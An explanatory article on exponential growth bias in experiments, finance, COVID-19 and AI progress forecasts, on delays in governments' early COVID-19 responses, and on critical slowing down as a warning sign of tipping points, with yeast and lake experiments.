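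In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers reported that seeing more data points did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curves and 20 seconds for each problem. Students who saw seven points gave estimates about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more points cover the same stretch of curve.

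One objection is that five numbers do not prove that a series is exponential. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches about 4,350 five years later. That answer is defensible, but a participant who gave it would have counted as badly biased. Fitting a polynomial doesn't explain, however, why two-thirds of participants answered below about 2,200. A polynomial through more points also rises faster, so people who reasoned this way should have given higher answers when they saw more data, but the students gave lower ones.

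### Loans and savings

The bias also appears to affect household finances, although it is harder to measure there. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If someone answers $1,100 and 10 percent, the true annual rate is about 18 percent, because the borrower repays the loan monthly and owes on average only a little over half of it.

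Households that made larger errors borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences. But the survey question is an indirect test of whether people understand compounding. In the $1,100 example, a calculation that accounts for the shrinking debt but ignores compounding gives 18.5 percent, almost the right answer, so the question mostly tests whether people notice that the debt shrinks.

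In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7 percent interest, $1,000 would compound to about $15,000 in that time, but a straight-line estimate gives $3,800.

*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) models the lifetime spending of people who underestimate exponential growth. In the model, someone in debt underestimates how quickly the debt will grow, spends too much now, and then has to cut back repeatedly as the real balance becomes clear. People could avoid this by getting help, but participants in a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) were too confident in their answers and in their ability to get them right with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff concluded that biased people seek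 too little help. This is in some tension with Stango and Zinman's finding that more biased households use financial advice more.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer point out in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that calculators remove arithmetic errors but don't help someone who has misunderstood how the quantity grows.

### Experiments during the pandemic

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested the tendency to underestimate exponential growth on coronavirus cases. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports their three online studies of Americans. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent on average. Conservatives understated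 it more than liberals did, and gave higher estimates for the early days.

In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people often assume steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than those of people who had not read the explanation, and they supported social distancing more strongly. In the third study, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted cases 15 days ahead. People who made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173 percent higher than people who answered in one step, and they also supported distancing more strongly.

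The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the evidence on estimates. If the interventions had no effect, differences in support this large would still appear in about one in 50 studies like the second and one in 40 like the third. Lammers and his colleagues also measured opinions right after the intervention, so the studies don't show whether anyone stayed at home more. However, a German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that brief teaching reduced the bias and raised approval of distancing.

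The success of intermediate guesses is surprising, because Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that extrapolating year by year was no better than making one large jump. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to work out the growth factor themselves, whereas the Americans knew the doubling time and each of their steps was exactly one doubling.

The way people describe growth can also make a large difference. In late March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Some students read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and others read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Protective measures would slow this to 9 percent a day, or a doubling every eight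 days. Half the students answered in numbers of cases and half in days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, daily percentages | Median answer, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases that the measures would avoid in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until 1,000,000 cases without measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
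| Days that the measures would gain | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Asking how many days an outbreak will take to reach a given size turns the problem into one of addition. If cases double every three days, going from 974 to about a million takes ten doublings, or 30 days. Asking how many cases there will be after 30 days requires doubling 974 ten times, which few people do well in their heads.

Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. After the students had given their own estimates, Schonger and Sele asked them how others had answered the question about growth without measures. More than 80 percent of those who had estimated case numbers thought the others had guessed too low, but most had just guessed too low themselves.

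### Charts

A logarithmic chart gives each tenfold increase the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, which people extend quite accurately. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Volunteers underestimated most with ordinary charts whose vertical axis ran up to 10,000, as it would if the chart also included a country with a much larger outbreak. With logarithmic charts, their answers were close to correct for the slowest-growing virus, which spread at an average of 31 percent a day. At the faster rates, logarithmic charts were mostly no better than ordinary ones with a suitable axis.

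Part of that accuracy may have been luck. The growth rates in the experiment fell over time, so the lines on the logarithmic charts bent slightly downwards. Anyone who extended them as straight lines would have guessed too high, which could have hidden some underestimation.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that logarithmic scales and mathematical knowledge both reduced errors in judging exponential growth. But according to *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, both linear and logarithmic scales can mislead when used in the wrong context. Plain numbers may be better than either. Timmers and Wagenaar found in 1977 that people extrapolate better from tables than from graphs. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar reached a similar conclusion about COVID-19 cases in 2021, and also found that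 people with a stronger bias were less likely to follow safety measures.

### Possible causes

The most common explanation is that people extend a straight line. In the Swiss experiment, 26 percent of 974 is about 253 cases, and adding that number every day for 30 days gives about 8,600. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to this than to a million, but it is high enough that the typical student seems to have allowed for some compounding. Ciccione and colleagues found that people tended to mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one, which steepens much less. Wagenaar proposed that people recognize exponential growth but underestimate its rate. Keren (1984) defended that view in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* but conceded that the mental process was unclear.

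Another possibility is that people start from the latest figure and adjust too little for the trend. Harvey and Reimers (2012) ruled this out as a general explanation because people forecast too much change when a series was flattening or rising only gently. Their remaining explanation was that people have adapted to a world in which most trends flatten. If so, guessing low is a sensible habit that fails when a trend continues.

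### Projecting growth past its bend

People who underestimate exponential growth are often right about the outcome, because real growth runs into limits. Lammers and his colleagues told people that US cases kept doubling every three days, which was about right at the time. The country had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March 2020, and at that rate it would have had 6.4 million by mid-April. The actual count was a little over 600,000. Someone who compounded correctly but assumed the rate would last would have overestimated the count about tenfold, because people had changed their behaviour and fewer were catching the virus.

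Chipmakers made a similar mistake with clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Clock speed had risen exponentially for decades when Intel introduced the Pentium 4 in 2000, at up to 1.5 billion cycles a second. Intel expected the design to reach 10 billion, but the fastest version reached 3.8 billion in 2004, because faster chips produced too much heat. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially, so extrapolating that trend would have worked well.

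### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. It concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared people who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes to those who dismissed COVID-19 while the numbers were small. He blamed both errors on a failure to understand exponentials. His evidence came partly from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Schrittwieser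 predicted that models would complete tasks lasting a full eight-hour working day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

Schrittwieser was right about the trend, but that doesn't prove that the people who disagreed were biased. People with exponential growth bias forecast too low even when they assume that growth will continue. Sceptics may understand compounding but forecast too low because they expect shortages of money, chips or data to slow growth. The only way to tell the two groups apart is to ask forecasters what growth rate they assumed.

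Benchmark scores also don't grow exponentially, because they can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose that a model's odds of answering correctly double every six months, starting from a score of 10 percent. The score rises to 18 percent after six months and 88 percent after three years. Extending the first step in a straight line would give a three-year forecast of only 59 percent. The forecast is too low because the score follows an S-curve, and the same straight line would eventually pass 100 percent.

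Forecasters also erred when asked for a date, the form of question on which Swiss students did best. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Nobody had given the forecasters a doubling time for mathematical ability, so they had no growth curve to misread. They more likely erred because they did not foresee new training methods and how much companies would spend on them. The errors on different benchmarks are also not independent evidence, since the same few models set most of the records.

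The bias may still play a part, since Lammers and his colleagues cite studies that found it even among people with mathematical training. But people could also overestimate future growth. Critics of extrapolations like Schrittwieser's point out that an S-shaped curve can fit the same data and then level off, and nine months of correct forecasts cannot rule this out. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

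## How governments and health agencies responded to early COVID-19

Misjudged growth and late estimates of R explain only part of the slow response to COVID-19. Officials also had to notice the first cases, agree on what they meant and persuade ministers to act, and they lost time at every step. Two official reviews trace these delays. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote *COVID-19* (2021) at the request of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member states. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025) condenses some 800 pages of findings on how the UK's four governments made decisions.

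### From Wuhan to a global alarm

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, saw a cluster of patients with unexplained pneumonia, many of whom worked at or had visited one seafood market. On 30 December the city's health commission warned hospitals in an internal notice, which leaked online the same day. On 31 December the commission announced 27 cases and said investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people.

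On 3 January, his first day back at work, Jeremy Farrar emailed two senior colleagues about the outbreak. He was then head of the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research. In an account that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence, he describes earlier outbreaks as warnings of what would inevitably come. SARS had killed 774 people in 2003 and cost about $40 billion. The next year bird flu struck Vietnam, where it killed roughly 60 percent of those who caught it but infected no more than about 100 people. Someone else could have concluded from the same outbreaks that new viruses cause alarm and then subside.

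The evidence in January was mixed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let laboratories elsewhere design tests, and Thailand reported the first case outside China two days later. But Wuhan announced no new cases for more than a week, and on 14 January WHO was still repeating that the Chinese investigation had found no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist leading a Chinese government team, confirmed on television that it did. China closed off Wuhan three days later.

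WHO's formal alarm is a "public health emergency of international concern", which its director-general declares on the advice of an expert committee. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether to recommend declaring one. The director-general declared the emergency on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. Common Dreams (2021), an American news site, reported that the independent panel that reviewed the response thought he should have declared it on 22 January, and that formal procedures had held WHO back.

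An earlier emergency declaration might have changed little. *Report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2021), a *Lancet* article on the panel's findings, notes that most countries did not respond forcefully to the declaration when it came. Many waited until 11 March, when the WHO director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal effect under the international rules of the time. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" in which many more countries could have taken steps to contain the virus.

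### February and March in the UK

SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, first met on 22 January (Hallett, 2025). All four UK governments knew of a worst-case scenario in which up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus. Hallett, the judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that the governments should have sped up their response in February and did not. The health department gave misleading assurances about its preparations, and many people believed that the UK was ready. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine.

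By 12 March the UK had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had been trying to make people in Downing Street understand the urgency, and that he thought a key point was that the reported numbers still looked small. By the next day it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The government's plan to slow the spread without stopping it now threatened to overwhelm hospitals.

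On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others, and told whole households to isolate if one member fell ill. A week later Johnson ordered people to stay at home, in a television address that 27 million people watched, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

### What a week was worth

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and estimated that this would have reduced deaths in England by 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48 percent. The percentage comes from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and from a model by Knock and colleagues. Their paper estimated 48,600 deaths in England's first wave, and 25,600 if the lockdown had started a week earlier. The second estimate had a 95 percent range of 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have prevented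 between about a fifth and two-thirds of the deaths.

The report's executive summary nevertheless claimed that modelling had "established" the reduction. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics, objected that this overstated the certainty. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the summary described the 23,000 as the effect of moving the lockdown alone. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have had a smaller effect. In a published reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

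Columbia University epidemiologists Pei, Kandula and Shaman ran a similar calculation for the United States. They estimated how fast the virus was spreading in each county from reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements, then simulated the same fall in transmission starting a week earlier. In the first version of their paper, from May 2020, this would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55 percent of the total. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83 percent.

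Modeling studies of other countries also found that acting a few days earlier or later greatly changed the number of cases. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning et al., 2020) modeled Germany's restrictions starting five days earlier or later. According to a review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, this shift made at least a threefold difference in total cases. The review also cites a model estimating that China would have had 40,991 cases by the end of April if it had acted five days sooner and 351,874 if it had acted five days later.

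The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the effect follows from the growth rate. In Dehning's model, infectious people passed on the virus at a rate of 0.41 a day and recovered at 0.12 a day, so infections grew at 0.29 a day, or about fourfold in five days. Any model in which infections grow that fast until restrictions start, and then shrink, will give a similar result.

The more doubtful assumption is that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. In the English calculation, the government would have asked people to stay away from each other on 9 March, when the country had reported about 320 cases and a handful of deaths. Fear of the disease kept many people at home in late March, but they had less reason to be afraid two weeks before. The models' end date also matters. Someone who escaped infection in spring could still catch the virus in winter, so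 the models count some postponed deaths as avoided. Postponing infections still helped, because doctors learned in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and vaccination began in December.

Other critics doubt that compulsory lockdowns did much. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from UK death records and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. The best-known sceptical study, a meta-analysis by Herby, Jonung and Hanke, estimated that lockdowns in spring 2020 reduced deaths by only about 3 percent. That figure compares strict rules with mild ones, so it excludes the effect of voluntary caution. Neither result contradicts the modelled benefit of acting sooner, because the model also moved the voluntary measures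 earlier.

Comparisons between places suggest smaller effects than the models do. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day on average, though regions that acted late took much longer to peak. However, the study measured the date of the peak, and two epidemics can peak on nearly the same day with very different numbers of cases and deaths.

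### Where the time went

Part of the delay came from the rules for who counted as a case. In the first weeks, many countries tested only people who had been to China or had met a known patient. These rules made local spread almost impossible to find, because a patient who had caught the virus from a stranger in their own country did not qualify for a test. Officials then took the lack of local cases as a sign that the virus was not spreading.

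Italy found its first known local case on 20 February because an anaesthetist in the town of Codogno tested a man with severe pneumonia, although the national rules did not call for it. In California, doctors at a university hospital asked for a test for a patient who had arrived on 19 February with no relevant travel or contacts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ordered the test on 23 February, had the result three days later and widened its testing criteria the next day.

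China repeatedly changed its definition of a COVID-19 case. Tsang and colleagues later estimated that three of these changes multiplied the share of infections counted as cases by about 7, 3 and 4 respectively. They also estimated that China would have recorded about 232,000 cases by 20 February, instead of about 55,000, if it had used the broadest definition from the beginning.

Narrow case definitions seemed reasonable because tests were scarce. The CDC sent its own test kits to state laboratories in early February, but one component was faulty, and until 29 February emergency rules kept most other laboratories from using tests they had designed themselves. When a country has few tests, doctors save them for the patients most likely to be infected, so they find few unexpected cases and the government sees little reason to buy more tests.

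Scientists also waited for agreement. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one of the government's modelling advisers complained that SAGE and its modelling group required comparable estimates from several independent teams. On 11 February, Imperial College published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die, but the modelling group did not include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

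Early estimates of the doubling time differed by a factor of three, so waiting for a second team was understandable. But *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* argues that when an epidemic grows this fast, there is effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding. Delaying measures to learn more makes sense only once other measures have suppressed transmission.

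British planners had prepared for influenza, which usually has a shorter generation time than COVID-19. This leaves little time to trace contacts, but manufacturers can produce a new influenza vaccine within months, so a plan for influenza aims to slow the epidemic and protect hospitals until the vaccine arrives. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Anthony Costello, a professor of global health and a critic of the government, told the Inquiry that the government asked its modellers only about slowing the spread and not about testing, tracing and isolation, according to a summary by NHS Providers, the association of English health service trusts.

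The same aim made acting too early seem dangerous. If restrictions can last only a few months and most people will catch the virus eventually, the best time to start is shortly before the peak, because restrictions that end too soon only delay the epidemic. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a UK modelling study, first tested 12 weeks of measures that began six weeks before the expected peak, and warned that a national starting date could be too early in some places and too late in others. Some officials also worried that people would tire of restrictions, known as "behavioural fatigue". Hallett criticises the lack of accountability for that advice. Waiting until shortly before the peak is sound for a temporary slowdown, but not for a government that intends to hold infections down until a vaccine exists. According to the Inquiry, the UK government never gave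 SAGE clearly stated objectives, so advisers could not know which of these two aims to plan for.

Advice also had no clear route to a decision. SAGE does not make policy. The BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in* reports that Whitty called a national lockdown the "very big new idea" of the pandemic and said that independent scientists could hardly start planning one unless a senior politician told them to. Ministers were unlikely to ask for a plan that no adviser had mentioned. In mid-March, when decisions mattered most, the government set up new ministerial groups, and Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, found it unclear how scientific advice was reaching them.

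### Places that acted sooner

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of how well countries had prepared for epidemics, placed the United States first, the UK second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand 35th. It did not include Taiwan.

Taiwan had set up a permanent epidemic command centre after SARS. On 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan announced its 27 cases, officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. They activated the command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. Within days they had linked the national health insurance database to immigration records, so doctors could see whether a patient had recently travelled. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

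South Korea had learned from MERS, another coronavirus, which infected 186 people there in 2015 and killed 38. Hospitals lacked tests during that outbreak. The government afterwards changed the law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and gave health officials access to phone and payment records for tracing contacts. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, officials called test manufacturers to a meeting. They approved the first test a week later. An outbreak in a church in the city of Daegu took off in mid-February, and laboratories could soon test more than 10,000 people a day. Daily cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell below 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

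New Zealand had prepared much less. Its plan was for influenza, like the UK's, and an audit in April 2020 found that its contact tracers had been overstretched in March, with fewer than 100 new cases a day. On 23 March, with 102 cases and no deaths, the government changed its aim to eliminating the virus and announced a strict lockdown. The prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said, "We currently have 102 cases. But so did Italy once." By 8 June the country had no known active cases, and by the end of the year it had recorded 25 deaths.

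Geography helped all three. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. New Zealand also had more time, because its first case came at the end of February, after its officials had seen the outbreaks in Wuhan and northern Italy. But geography doesn't explain everything, since South Korea had the largest known outbreak outside China in late February and still brought it under control. New Zealand's experience also suggests that people may accept restrictions before they see deaths, at least where a government explains its reasons well.

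### The cost of alarm in 2009

Eleven years earlier, governments had been accused of overreacting to a pandemic. A new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic that June. Early estimates of how deadly it was came largely from patients sick enough to go to hospital, so they missed most mild cases. England's chief medical officer published a worst-case scenario of 65,000 deaths in the UK, where the virus killed 457 people. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used fewer than six million.

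In 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the *British Medical Journal* reported that some experts who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies. An independent review for WHO found no evidence of wrongdoing. A later study estimated the global death toll at about 284,000, some fifteen times the number confirmed by laboratories. The official British review judged the UK's response proportionate, but the public mostly remembered the pandemic as a false alarm.

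That memory may have slowed governments in 2020, but there is little evidence that it did. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, told members of Parliament in 2021 that in February 2020 Johnson had regarded COVID-19 as a scare story and called it "the new swine flu". Cummings had left on bad terms and had reason to make Johnson look careless. Swine flu did give scientists good reason to distrust early fatality estimates, which may be partly why they wanted several in 2020.

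A false alarm can cost far less than a missed one. The UK spent about £1.2 billion on preparing for and responding to swine flu, while the government's COVID-19 measures cost roughly £370 billion. If an earlier alarm had saved a tenth of that, the savings would have covered about 30 responses on the scale of 2009. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for early action, because closing borders and businesses costs far more than buying vaccines. Officials can also get more blame for a false alarm than credit for preventing an epidemic. In 2009 they were blamed for unused vaccines, but if they had stopped the new coronavirus in January 2020, few people would have known what they had prevented.

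### What officials could have known

Hindsight makes January 2020 look clearer than it was. Farrar's email stands out because the outbreak became a pandemic, and no inquiry collects the worried emails about outbreaks that died out. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response is right that governments ignored years of warnings that a pandemic was inevitable. Those warnings were a reason to buy equipment and build laboratories in advance, but they did not identify which outbreak would become a pandemic.

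By late February, China had locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, Italy had found a large outbreak with no known source, and the UK had its own worst-case figures. Officials should have started buying tests, dropped the travel requirement for testing and drawn up a lockdown plan then. The case for these steps does not depend on a model or an exact reproduction number, because all three would have been useful even if the outbreak had faded. The claim that the UK could have avoided a lockdown altogether is much weaker. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says only that earlier restrictions might have made one shorter or unnecessary.

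Autumn 2020 provides the best evidence that missing information was not the whole problem. By then the UK had far more tests, a weekly survey of infections and the experience of the spring. The Inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened or prevented the one that England began on 5 November. Advisers in Wales recommended tighter restrictions on 5 October, but the government did not impose a two-week lockdown until 23 October. Ministers had reason to hesitate, since another lockdown would close businesses and isolate people again, but they knew by then how fast cases grew. When the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, all four governments postponed their planned reopenings so that more people could be vaccinated.

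## How critical slowing down signals an approaching tipping point

A lake that is about to turn murky recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, such as a storm that washes in extra nutrients. This critical slowing down happens before the lake changes, whereas the epidemic that officials were trying to recognize in early 2020 was already growing. Critical slowing down is the basis of a statistical test that researchers have tried on yeast, lakes and infectious diseases.

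### A ball in a flattening valley

A system near a stable state can be pictured as a ball in a valley full of syrup so thick that the ball rolls back to the bottom without overshooting. The bottom is the stable state, and the steepness of the sides is the strength of the feedback that holds the system there. Small random pushes keep knocking the ball away. In a steep valley it returns quickly, so each push has little lasting effect. If the valley gets shallower, the ball returns more slowly, the pushes add up, and it wanders further. Its position at any moment also depends more on where it was a moment earlier. At the tipping point the valley floor is flat and nothing brings the ball back.

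The standard equation for this is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the resting point, λ is the recovery rate and σ is the strength of the random pushes. In a short time dt, recovery shrinks x by a fraction λ dt, and a random push, σ dW, changes it by an amount with variance σ² dt. Without pushes, x would shrink as e^(−λt), losing about 63 percent of its size in a time 1/λ.

The variance of x follows from a balance. Recovery multiplies x by 1 − λ dt, so it multiplies the variance V by about 1 − 2λ dt, while the pushes add σ² dt. Gains and losses are equal when 2λV = σ², which gives

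V = σ²/(2λ)

After an interval Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of any displacement in x remains on average, and the rest of the new reading is fresh noise. The correlation between successive readings is therefore e^(−λΔt). The table sets both σ and Δt to 1.

| Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
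| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance increases tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. As λ approaches zero, the variance grows without limit and the correlation approaches one.

Variance is the less reliable signal, because stronger pushes raise it even if λ stays the same. They leave the correlation unchanged as long as each push is independent of the last. Researchers therefore prefer to see both rise together. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, estimate λ itself. They plot how far the system moves in the next instant against its present position, and the slope of that line near the resting point is −λ.

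### Which thresholds slow recovery

Recovery slows before any bifurcation at which the recovery rate λ reaches zero. The best-known case is the fold, which occurs in the lake equation dx/dt = m − x², where λ is 2√m. Much of the warning comes late, because the outside condition m must fall by three-quarters before λ halves and by 99 percent before λ falls tenfold.

Epidemics cross a different kind, the transcritical bifurcation, in which two states exchange stability. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review, shows this with a simple model in which people recover without becoming immune. If I is the share of the population that is infected, then

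dI/dt = βI(1 − 1/R0 − I)

When R0 is below one, the stable state is no infection (I = 0), and small outbreaks die away at a rate of γ(1 − R0), where γ is the rate at which infected people recover. When R0 is above one, a steady level of infection is stable instead. The rate λ at which the system returns to its stable state shrinks in proportion to the distance between R0 and one, so it halves when R0 gets halfway to one.

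A system's recovery from small disturbances also slows before a steady state gives way to regular cycles. Recovery does not slow when one large shock pushes the system out of a state whose stability has not weakened, so slowing does not precede every sudden change.

### From the formulas to a test

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) brought together work from several fields and became the standard reference for the idea. It suggested that the same generic signals might appear in a wide class of systems, from ecosystems to financial markets and the climate, but conceded that predicting tipping points is extremely difficult.

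Researchers can rarely push an ecosystem and time its recovery, so they rely on its natural fluctuations. They first remove the trend by subtracting a moving average. Otherwise, a quantity that rose steadily for a month without fluctuating would still have a large variance and a strong correlation, because all its early readings would be low and all its late ones high. If the average follows the data too closely, however, subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that researchers are looking for.

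They then calculate the variance and correlation in a rolling window, say the latest 28 readings, updating the results with each new reading. As with estimates of R, short windows give imprecise results and long ones mix old conditions with new. With 28 readings and a true correlation of 0.37, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.35, so a rise to 0.90 would be clear but a rise to 0.50 would not.

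Kendall's τ measures how consistently the results rise over time. It compares every pair of values and subtracts the share of pairs that fall from the share that rise. Suppose the variance in five successive windows is 2, 3, 2.5, 4 and 5. Of the ten possible pairs, nine rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. A τ of 1 means the values rise at every step, and a τ of zero means they have no overall direction.

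A high τ is weaker evidence than it appears, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so the statistic changes smoothly and can climb for a long time by chance. Researchers therefore generate thousands of artificial series, either by shuffling the readings or by simulating a system that is not approaching a threshold. The p-value is the share of these series whose τ is at least as high as that of the real one.

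### Yeast and a lake

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) gives the cleanest demonstration, using baker's yeast grown in sucrose. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours release, and a population that is too sparse cannot sustain itself. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each culture, such as one part in 750, into fresh liquid. This dilution acted as a death rate that they could control.

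At a 250-fold dilution, every yeast population survived. Between 500-fold and 1,600-fold, populations above a critical density settled at a stable level and sparser ones died out. As the dilution increased, the critical density rose and the stable density fell until the two met, and beyond that point every population collapsed. Earlier laboratory studies of water fleas and cyanobacteria had looked for warning signals without directly measuring where the tipping point was.

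Well before the fold, the populations became more fragile. When the team put cultures in salty liquid for a day, those at low dilutions recovered and those at higher dilutions died out, although all had been stable beforehand.

The standard deviation of the population density also began to rise at about 1,000-fold dilution, and it more than doubled before the fold. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, more than quadrupled because the mean was falling as well. Fluctuations went from staying correlated for less than two days to more than a week. By the formulas above, a recovery time 3.5 times longer should raise the standard deviation about 1.9 times, so the results roughly agree with the theory. Another proposed signal, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, did not change.

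Dai and colleagues held at least 46 populations at each dilution until the populations settled, then compared them for five days. Nobody has these advantages outside a laboratory. People monitoring a lake, for example, have only one lake, and it changes while they observe it.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried the method on a whole lake in Michigan. Small fish dominated the lake and ate zooplankton, tiny animals that eat algae. The team set out to tip the lake into a state in which largemouth bass keep the small fish down. The lake held about 39 adult bass in early 2008. The team added 12 that July and 30 more in two batches in summer 2009, and the bass produced about 1,300 young that year. By mid-August 2010 the food web resembled that of a neighbouring lake with plenty of bass, which the team had left alone for comparison.

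They tracked algae by measuring chlorophyll daily in both lakes and analyzed the data in a 28-day rolling window. Windows shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results. To estimate recovery, they fitted a line predicting each day's chlorophyll from the previous day's and subtracted its slope from one. The slope estimates the correlation e^(−λΔt), so this return rate falls to zero as λ does. In the altered lake, the return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. For much of that time, the variance was also far higher than in the comparison lake.

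These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but after it had begun. By July 2009 the lake had already received two batches of bass, and its algae levels were fluctuating widely. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method can detect a shift in progress than that it can predict one.

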